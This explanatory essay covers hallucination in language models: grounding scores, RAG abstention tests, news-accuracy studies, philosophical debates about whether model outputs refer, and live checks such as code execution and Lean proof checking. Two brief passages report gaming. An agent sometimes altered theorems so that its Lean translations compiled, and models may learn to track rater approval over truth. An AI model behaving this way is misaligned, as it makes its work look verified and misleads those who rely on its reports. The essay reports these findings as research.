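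score = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H measures uncertainty in bits and is at most one bit for a yes-or-no outcome such as "correct or incorrect". If both error rates are 10%, then e = 0.1 + 0.1/1 = 0.2, H is 0.72, and the score is 0.28 bits. An effective error rate of 5% gives a score of 0.71 bits.

Deiseroth and colleagues calculate the score only on questions the model gets right with the full text, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't distort it. Parcalabescu reports scores of 0.55 to 0.6 on five of six dataset settings, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the text was insufficient, the training cut wrong answers by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training, without lowering accuracy on the original text. Instructions alone weren't enough, since all the models compared had instructions to abstain when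 the evidence was missing.

Parcalabescu reads a score above 0.5 as proof that more than half of what the model does comes from the document. This reading is loose because the score is measured in bits, and an effective error rate of 9% already lowers it to about 0.56. Parcalabescu also argues that a weak Morgana would only make the score too pessimistic. For the soundness error, it seems more likely to make the score too optimistic, because a Morgana that missed ways to mislead Arthur would make the model look sounder than it is. This is less of a concern in practice, since Parcalabescu reports that the sentences chosen by the shortcut agree closely with those from an exhaustive search.

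On 12 August 2026, researchers at Aleph Alpha, the German company that developed the method, tried it on legal work. They asked 100 questions about whether a hydrogen pipeline project met particular legal conditions, using the project's public case file. The file contained answers to 78. For the other 22, the right response was that the file didn't settle the matter. The table shows how often each model gave that response.

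| Model | Correct abstentions, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha's 30-billion-parameter model, with the new training | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 each |
| Aleph Alpha's model, with standard training | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 |

In one question, the file contained a statement that hydrogen pipelines in general are in the overriding public interest. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 cited this as proof that one particular exemption was necessary, a claim that appeared nowhere in the file. The retrieved text was relevant and true, but it did not support that conclusion.

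The specially trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts in all, compared with 15 for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was the most accurate overall, so the specially trained model must have abstained on at least 10 questions that the file did answer. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, as with the penalties in scoring. The test was small, each model answered each question only once, and the company was testing its own method.

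### When the document and the model's memory disagree

A model that answers from documents may still fall back on what it learned in training when the documents don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested this in RAG systems from OpenAI, Google and the vendor CustomGPT.ai, using questions whose answers were missing from the documents. Depending on the system and its setup, between 0 and 98% of responses broke the rule against answering such questions. These violations were the largest source of hallucination. Only about 2% of each system's answers were wrong despite retrieved sources. Some systems also abstained when they should have answered. CustomGPT.ai included citations in 11% of its abstentions, a sign that it had usable evidence.

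It is sometimes fine for a model to fill a gap in its documents from memory. Someone who asks a travel company's assistant for the capital of France probably doesn't mind where the answer comes from. Answering from memory is a fault when the user believes the answer comes from the company's documents, or when the answer couldn't have been in the model's training data, as with the deadline in a private contract.

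A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) breaks questions into small parts and compares how a model uses the evidence for each part under different conditions. One of its datasets has 3,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The software company Prediction Guard reports that hallucinations in the study depended less on whether the search had found the right documents than on how the model used them, and that the model repeatedly relied on its training over the evidence.

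When a document conflicts with what a model learned in training, no fixed rule about which to follow works everywhere. If a web page names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model should rely on its training. If a contract sets an unusual ten-day deadline, the model should follow the contract, even if thousands of contracts in its training data set longer ones. A model trained always to follow the document, or always to follow its memory, will get one of these cases wrong.

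A model that follows documents perfectly repeats their errors. If 3% of the relevant passages are false, about 3% of its answers will be false, even though its citation recall and precision are both 100% and every citation is faithful. Parcalabescu makes the same point about Merlin-Arthur training, which treats misinformation in the documents as proof.

*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes a system that extracts claims from the retrieved passages, uses a program to detect contradictions between sources, and gives the model only the claims that pass this check. If the passages as a whole look unreliable, the system discards them and has the model answer from memory. It also measures how diverse the sources are, since a hundred copies of one fabricated story would otherwise look like independent confirmation.

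Sources written by language models make this harder. *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (Tech Times UK, November 2026) described a Washington Post investigation that found fictional contests, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts in AI-generated voter guides. Some chatbots had repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. When a chatbot cites such a site, the source may exist, support the claim and be cited faithfully, even though the election isn't taking place.

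### How often news answers go wrong

The largest public studies of sourced answers are about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) worked with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, including the BBC. Their journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study.

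Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. So 25% of the answers had a significant problem but no significant inaccuracy, and checking only whether the answers were true would have missed more than half of the faulty ones.

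In a newer study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI, experts judged 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts (*Introducing NewsBench*). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. The headline failure rate for those answers was 90%, but it also counts political slant and citations to state-controlled media, so it is a poor measure of truthfulness.

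In the same study, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT in 35% of answers about foreign policy (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). A state outlet can be the right source for what its government claims, but it's a poor one for whether the claim is true. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, so, as in 2023, readers couldn't judge the sourcing by how good an answer looked.

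Failure rates can be higher still on topics chosen to be difficult. In an August 2025 test by NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew to be false, so neither figure is an error rate for everyday use.

For most readers, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, which also returns pages with false claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the two during an election. People who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent as people who used internet search. The study covered one country and a handful of models in short sessions, but it suggests that frequent errors in individual answers don't have to leave users worse informed.

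### Benchmarks and repeated questions

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks are designed to separate sources of error. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025) describes the December 2025 version, which tests models on answering questions about images, answering from memory, answering with a search tool, and writing long answers based on a supplied document. The long-answer task is the only one that tests document grounding in isolation.

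Google's own Gemini 3 Pro came first with an overall score of 69%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored around 62%, according to KnowTechie. KnowTechie concluded that roughly one in three chatbot answers can be wrong, but the overall score combines four different tests, and a weak result on images lowers it even if the model follows documents well. All three models are old by now, so the scores are more useful for showing that a model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another than for judging current assistants.

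For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They analysed responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

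Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the recurring faults were ones that a citation doesn't reveal. Models presented outdated figures or policies as current, and gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it. For example, a government page about England can fully support the claim that "prescriptions cost £9.90 per item", but the claim can still mislead a reader in Wales, where prescriptions are free. The claim needs a place and a date before anyone can apply the attribution test.

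In an earlier trial, reported in August 2026, Full Fact tested models on claims so new that there was often no reliable source to retrieve. From February, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their own fact check, and asked again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. The reporters recorded 39 major errors in five months, but the report doesn't give the number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

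Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT mistook an AI-generated image of the Earth for a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. In another case, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. The links it gave as evidence led to fake news articles.

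Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections are fair and limit what the trial shows about current products, but they don't affect the comparison between a model's answers before and after a fact check appeared.

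The results of that comparison were mixed. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture from a Ryanair flight gave a correct answer after Full Fact published its article. For the image of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct their answers, while two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but now said that he wasn't the mayor. Even the successful corrections depended on a person first finding out where the picture came from.

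## What connects a model's words to things in the world

Someone who checks an answer against a document assumes that the words in both stand for something. A sentence can be true or false only if it means something, and even a false sentence about a person has to pick out that person. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it stands for "reference."

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, you see that ants have happened to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, then texts you the same words. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

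If a model outputs the same sentence, it may be more like Luke's text or more like the ants' trail. If it is like the trail, the sentence is neither true nor false, and calling it a hallucination would be a mistake. Whether the model asserts anything is a separate question, since a photocopy of Luke's message would still be about Peano even though a photocopier makes no assertions.

### The dictionary and the octopus

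In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols could mean something without an interpreter. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up the characters for "horse" and find only more characters, with nothing to connect any of them to a horse. A computer that only manipulates symbols seems to be in the same position, even though people can read a meaning into its symbols.

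Harnad's own answer was to tie the basic symbols to the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes through its sensors could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

Language models work with lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that using vectors doesn't remove the difficulty, since a vector computed from text seems no more connected to horses than a word is. They also think Harnad's answer is incomplete, because linking the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse connects one representation to another, and something still has to connect the image to horses. Document grounding has the same limitation. A contract can support a claim about a supplier only if the word "supplier" in the contract already refers to a company.

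In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

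1. The meaning of a message is a relation between its words and what the sender intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. The octopus has access only to the form of the messages, meaning the signals and the order they come in.
3. Form alone isn't enough to work out what the senders intend to communicate.
4. So the octopus can't learn what the messages mean.
5. A model trained only on text is in the octopus's position, so it can't learn what its words mean either.

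Bender and Koller expected the speakers to notice the octopus if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. It has never encountered a coconut, so it would have no sensible answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so the prediction has failed. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. Even if the speakers never noticed the switch, the octopus's signals about coconuts would still have no apparent connection to coconuts.

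Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, challenges the third step by arguing that statistical analysis often recovers things that nobody recorded in the data. In a well-known result from 2013, a program that learned word vectors from plain text placed "king" and "queen" about as far apart, and in about the same direction, as "man" and "woman", although nobody had labeled any words as masculine. Training on text therefore doesn't rule out learning something about meaning. However, Grindrod accepts that this doesn't settle the question of reference, because a model could represent how "king" differs from "queen" without any connection to actual queens.

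### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form doesn't determine reference, but they deny that a model's input is only form. Suppose Luke knows of Peano only from the line "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Everything substantial he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and the line would be true when Luke repeats it. It is false, so something other than his beliefs must determine whom he is talking about.

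According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s, a word is connected to a thing by the word's history. People gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached whoever wrote the line that Luke read. Luke can refer to Peano by name because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Much the same applies to ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and call it a beech, they still say something false.

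A model trained on the line that Luke read receives a word with the same history, so the question is whether the model also belongs to the community. To make its membership plausible, Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has contact with others only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write ordinary messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

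The main objection is that a word's history doesn't determine what it refers to unless the speaker intends to use the word as others did. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to their pet aardvark. The name's history leads back to the emperor, but the owner uses it to refer to the aardvark because they don't intend to follow earlier usage. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some such intention, but argue that it must be undemanding, since young children refer to things without reflecting on their linguistic community. They leave open whether models can have this intention. The Izzy example doesn't settle the question, because Izzy is human and presumably has intentions.

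Philosophers who think models' words refer disagree about what connects those words to things. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), defends a Kripkean account, on which names refer through chains of communication. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human communication chains and argues that they refer because of the designers' intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem for relying on designers' intentions. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built an identical model to serve as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model produced meaningful text.

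Lederman and Mahowald develop a version of the causal theory that doesn't require the model to have intentions. A photocopy is meaningful because its words derive from an original that somebody wrote. But models also produce new sentences, which can't be copies. To explain these, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in a sentence with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The new sentence is meaningful because the new name keeps its reference and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

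By contrast, a program that picked single words at random might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Each word would have a meaning, but together they would not form a sentence, just as the ants' trail does not. Lederman and Mahowald think a language model is more like the first program, because it produces intelligible text as a result of being trained on intelligible text. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

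They then describe a case that their account can't easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before, so no history of use connects it to him.

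The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well, and for them the explanation's success is evidence that models have intentions. Another explanation is that readers connect the name to Robespierre when they recognise the description. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising reply for someone who denies that models have intentions, but they object that readers could interpret marks made by the wind in the same way.

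### Content from what training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a model's internal states instead of its words. They draw on philosophers' theories of how a brain state can be about something. According to these theories, a state is about flies, for example, if it carries information about flies and was selected for doing so by evolution, learning or training.

The second condition is needed for error to be possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken, whereas a frog's visual system can, because it has the function of signalling flies. It acquired that function because frogs whose visual systems responded to flies ate better and left more offspring. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, its visual system has misrepresented the dirt as a fly.

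Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. The models' information about the world is indirect, since it comes through text that people wrote. But most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, and their words still refer to it. The selection comes mainly from post-training. When raters reward true answers, training strengthens the internal states that help produce them, and it does so because those states carry information about the world. Pretraining is a harder case because it rewards only likely text, and the same difficulty arises for Butlin and Viebahn's descriptive function.

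Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, such a small part of training, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when GPT-3 already produced impressive text without it. This objection has weakened somewhat since 2024 because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a post about the final version of their paper, published in 2026, fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

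Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes the more fundamental objection that a model's words are connected to the world only through the people who rate its outputs. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects its detectors directly. But a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital loses reward only because a rater knows the answer is wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the model's states are still about Australia, and that borrowing only explains how they came to be. This reply is strongest when raters know the answer. When they don't, the states may instead have the function of tracking the raters' approval, as probably happened with the Llama models trained to satisfy customers. Training on tasks that a program scores fits the frog example better, because whether code passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. But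 passing tests gives the states a function that concerns how programs behave, which doesn't obviously extend to uranium or Australia.

The theory may also seem too broad. A reader of the 2026 post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't require a system to have a mind or understand language for its states to be about something, so they could allow a controller some very simple content. They also suggest that a model's states may have "alien" content that matches no human concept. If so, the state behind the word "horse" might be about something other than horses, even if the word refers to horses through its history.

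### Meaning from inference and from shared practice

A third approach is to explain meaning through the relations between words. In conceptual role theories, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied to language models in 2022, a term's meaning depends on its role in reasoning. The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who infers "It is cold and wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet", and can also infer each of those from the combined sentence, apparently understands "and". A model can learn this from text, since nothing in the world corresponds to "and" the way horses correspond to "horse".

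For most nouns, however, a word's role doesn't settle what it refers to. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers and taps contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone discovered the chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from "This is water", but their words referred to different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, and that coherence can't explain why one of them fits our world.

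Grindrod proposes looking at the practices of the people who use a language. Gareth Evans, a philosopher of language, distinguished the producers of a name from its consumers. Aristotle's acquaintances were producers of his name because they could recognise him and add new information about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer who relies on what the producers passed on, but we still refer to Aristotle when we use his name. Grindrod treats a text-trained model as a consumer of every name it uses. This view fits the intuition that the model depends on people for its connection to the world, while allowing that its words have meaning.

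Grindrod reaches a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory, in which words resemble inherited traits. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because doing so benefits speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement inherits this function from earlier ones, even if it fails to give its hearer a true belief. The function helps explain a model's output, because the model learned from a vast record of people using words for such purposes, but it plays no part in explaining why the ants traced their pattern.

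This approach has trouble with words whose reference changes with the situation, such as "that" or "he". Many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines what "that" refers to. Others appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what both parties can see, none of which is available to a model that only processes text. Grindrod accepts that this problem needs much more work. Evans himself thought that using a name requires intending to take part in a particular naming practice, a condition Grindrod drops.

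### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn the problem of ambiguous words into a general argument that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. Their premises are that what an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models can't have the right intentions.

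To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though everyone else can see the cricket bat and could interpret her sentence as true. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is usually about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. The speaker's intentions needn't be conscious; it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to use the word.

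To support the second premise, they argue that a model's training concerns only sequences of tokens and that its processing loses the information needed for meaning. For example, they say "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about cricket or caves. But this is true only of the input vector. Grindrod explains that a transformer's layers repeatedly rebuild each word's vector from the words around it, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about loans. This doesn't show that models have intentions, but it removes one reason for thinking they couldn't.

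Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from meaningless text. They answer that readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, you take "bats" to mean the animals because the answer would otherwise be useless. This is close to Mallory's view that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe.

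Two philosophers reject the argument from communicative intention. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that comes from the producer's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language itself, whatever its users have in mind. Pepp holds that human speech has both and a model's output has only the second. Sita's case shows that intentions matter when a speaker has them, which is compatible with Pepp's view. Nuhu Osman Attah goes further and, according to Reynolds (2026) in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, rejects both of the argument's premises, the one about what meaning requires and the one about what models lack.

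In a separate argument against Lederman and Mahowald, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes exactly the same strings as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on the community's texts would end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English texts, so what the texts mean seems to make no difference to the model. The example is harder to describe fully than it looks. People mostly write about what they take to be the case, so the community's surroundings or beliefs would also have to be very different for its strings to match. A defender of the causal theory can also accept the example, because the Twin Earth case shows that two speakers can be alike internally and still refer to different things.

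This dispute matters less in practice than one might expect. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a hallucination is false on its most natural reading but not strictly false. A tester can still grade that reading, and a reader who acts on it can still, for example, take the wrong dose of a drug.

### Maps of the world learned from text

Several experiments test how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of places, and whether two countries share a border, from the internal states of language models. Their predictions were better than chance for every model, and better still for larger models.

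Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grids out of text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples of which positions counted as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then apply related words to grids it hadn't seen, even rotated ones. Smaller models couldn't generalise this way on the grids. GPT-3 also did well at producing numerical codes for new colours after seeing examples such as [255, 0, 0] for red. By 2023 other researchers had compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that simple mathematical mappings could translate between their internal representations.

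These results count against a strong reading of the octopus argument, on which text contains almost no information about the world. The models are old and small by current standards, and the larger ones generally did better, so today's models probably recover more of this structure.

A structural match isn't enough for reference. Anyone can pair ten internal states with ten cities in more than 3.6 million ways, and for each one define a relation among the states that mirrors the distances between the cities. The match matters only if something makes those states represent the cities, such as how the model learned and uses them.

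Board games provide better evidence because researchers can test whether the model uses its internal map. A model trained only to predict legal moves is given lists of moves and never a board. Researchers have found that such models still encode the position of the pieces, and that these encodings affect the moves they predict. Tracking the board helps with the training task, so Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively conclude that text prediction alone can sometimes produce states that are about something. They limit this conclusion to areas with strict rules. The moves in a board game completely determine the position, whereas the text about a minor botanist may not determine the botanist's birthday.

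### What images and robots add

The obvious way to connect the octopus to the world is to let it see. Most leading assistants now accept images, but people disagree about how much this matters for meaning. David Chalmers argued in 2023 that thought doesn't require sensory grounding. This is easier to accept for thoughts about arithmetic than about the taste of coconut. Even if a mind without senses is possible, that wouldn't show that language models have thoughts.

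Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate sensory data from reference. Suppose implants recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did over their lifetimes, and developers trained a model to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. It would have far more information about the world than a text model, but the difference is one of degree. It would still learn only from records of other people's contact with the world, and its training would reward it for predicting those records. In their view, the extra information doesn't supply the missing selection history.

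They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. Using a language model to turn spoken requests into commands for a robot's separate controller doesn't give the model's words any new connection to things. But Google and Physical Intelligence train newer systems, such as Gemini Robotics and the π models, on images, language, the robot's own joint positions and its actions together. Training then preserves at least some internal states because they help the robot achieve the right result, such as getting a cup into a sink. Such a state is much closer to the frog's fly detector than anything in a text-only model is. In Evans's terms, a robot that can recognise and keep track of a particular cup begins to look like a producer.

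### Being wrong about the right person

DeepSeek-V3's answer that Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July was false because "Adam Kalai" refers to a particular man who was born on another day. On the causal theory, the name refers to him because its history runs back through his papers and web pages to Kalai himself. That history can connect the name to him without including his birthday. A better connection between the name and the man wouldn't have corrected the date. Similarly, Luke referred to Peano but still credited him with Gödel's proof.

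The functional theory also separates reference from accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can be about something even if it is usually wrong. A prey animal's alarm state is about predators, even though the animal may often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm harms it much less than a missed attack. Similarly, training could give a model's states the function of representing birthdays correctly, even if the model gets most obscure birthdays wrong.

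*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. One answer is that grounding makes it possible for a model's sentences to be wrong, which the ants' trail can't be. Grounding doesn't make any of those sentences true, and Reynolds adds that a system whose outputs have content may still be unable to detect and repair a new error.

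## How live checks let errors be found and corrected

Reynolds treats giving a system's words meaning and correcting its errors as separate achievements. On this account, errors are corrected not by a model alone but by an arrangement, which is the model together with the prompts, documents, tools, sensors and reviewers involved in a particular task. The same model can be part of one arrangement that catches arithmetic mistakes and another that catches no errors.

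A reviewer counts as part of the system only if their check can still change the system's output or what people accept from it. Otherwise, we would have to credit every chatbot with the error-correcting ability of all human science, since someone could check almost any claim.

### The same sentence from an assay and from a text pattern

Reynolds's main example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Suppose a laboratory writes it after testing the sample with a calibrated chemical assay, and a text-only model writes it because figures like this are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and is true in the same circumstances. But if the sample contains only 0.9 mg, the assay will normally give a different reading, while the model will still produce the same sentence.

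Reynolds calls an output answerable to its target to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. Corrective control is more demanding. It is the capacity for live correction, which means detecting and repairing a new mismatch through routes that are working now. It depends on five features, which the table illustrates with a laboratory whose instrument has started to read 10% too high.

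| Feature | What it requires | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Differences in the target reach the arrangement | More lead gives a higher reading |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard | A reference sample with 2.0 mg of lead reads 2.2 |
| Checking-route independence | The check doesn't just repeat the original error | Another laboratory certified the reference sample |
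| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | The readings are 10% too high |
| Effective uptake | The arrangement can make an improvement in time | A technician corrects 3.2 to 2.9 before the clinician reports it |

All five features have to lie on one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that checks its readings against a separate standard and raises correct alerts, all of which people ignore. This arrangement has the first four features, but it can't correct the thermometer's readings because nothing connects the alerts to what it does.

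The number of corrections is a poor measure of the ability to find and correct errors, since a very accurate instrument rarely needs correcting. Reynolds instead wants testers to report how often a setup corrects the errors that occur and how often it interferes with correct answers.

### Corrections inherited from training

Text-only models still benefit from other people's checks, because much of their training text comes from people who measured things, argued about them and corrected one another. If the effects of those corrections survive training, the model's output has what Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Learning from text isn't enough on its own. Propaganda can leave equally lasting patterns in a model, but propagandists adjust it to persuade an audience rather than to fit the facts.

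Live answerability requires a working way to detect new errors and correct the output. For example, when a model is trained with a program that scores its answers, the program can detect a wrong sum and training can adjust the model in response. Users later get a model that is better at arithmetic, but the program no longer checks its sums.

If a user points out a mistake and the assistant fixes it, the correction usually lasts only for that conversation.

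### Repeated sampling

The cheapest check is to ask the model again and see whether its answers agree. Suppose it has a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least two of three answers are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, the majority of three attempts is correct only 35.2% of the time. Voting reinforces the answer the model already favours, so it removes errors that vary between attempts but makes habitual errors look more certain.

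The two-answer check cut GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA by about two-thirds by withholding answers, including some right ones. A text-only model could not determine how much lead is in the sample by generating more answers. A hundred answers of "3.2 mg" would show only that the model treats this figure as typical.

### Running code

A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and revise the program. This catches crashes and failed tests, and the message often identifies the faulty line. Running the program doesn't catch mistakes that the tests miss. If a user asks for the median of a list and the only test is the list 1, 2, 3, a program that computes the mean will pass because the mean and median are both 2.

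*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the limit of live checks. Models translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A translation passed if the code compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated it as faithful to the original.

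GPT-5.2 passed on about 20% of the statements in a single attempt, and on 57.7% as part of an agent that could draft, search and read Lean's error messages. The error messages helped most, raising the pass rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on how strict the faithfulness threshold was, while search added 7 to 9.

However, 87.2% of the agent's translations compiled, far more than passed. Three human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but failed, and for 54 of them, a majority confirmed that the translation didn't match the original statement. Lean's messages helped more translations compile, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed on meaning. The agent had revised its code until it compiled, and sometimes changed the theorem in doing so.

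### Proof checkers

Besides checking that a statement is well formed, Lean can check that every step of a full proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Some of the strongest examples are the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November 2026, both with Lean versions.

The theorem concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, both formulas have more than two quintillion terms. The determinant has a shortcut, whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size n. The permanent has no such shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

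2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power.

A computer can check the proof that VP ≠ VNP, even though nobody could confirm the result by trying every possible method of calculation. Anthropic's Lean version of the proof has 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Aaronson considers this kind of certification considerably stricter than what journals normally demand (2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

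All five of Reynolds's features can be present when Lean checks a proof. Everything needed to decide whether a step follows is in the files, so the check needs no sensor. Lean applies fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's tendencies. When it rejects a faulty step, it reports where the fault is, and the model can then rewrite the step.

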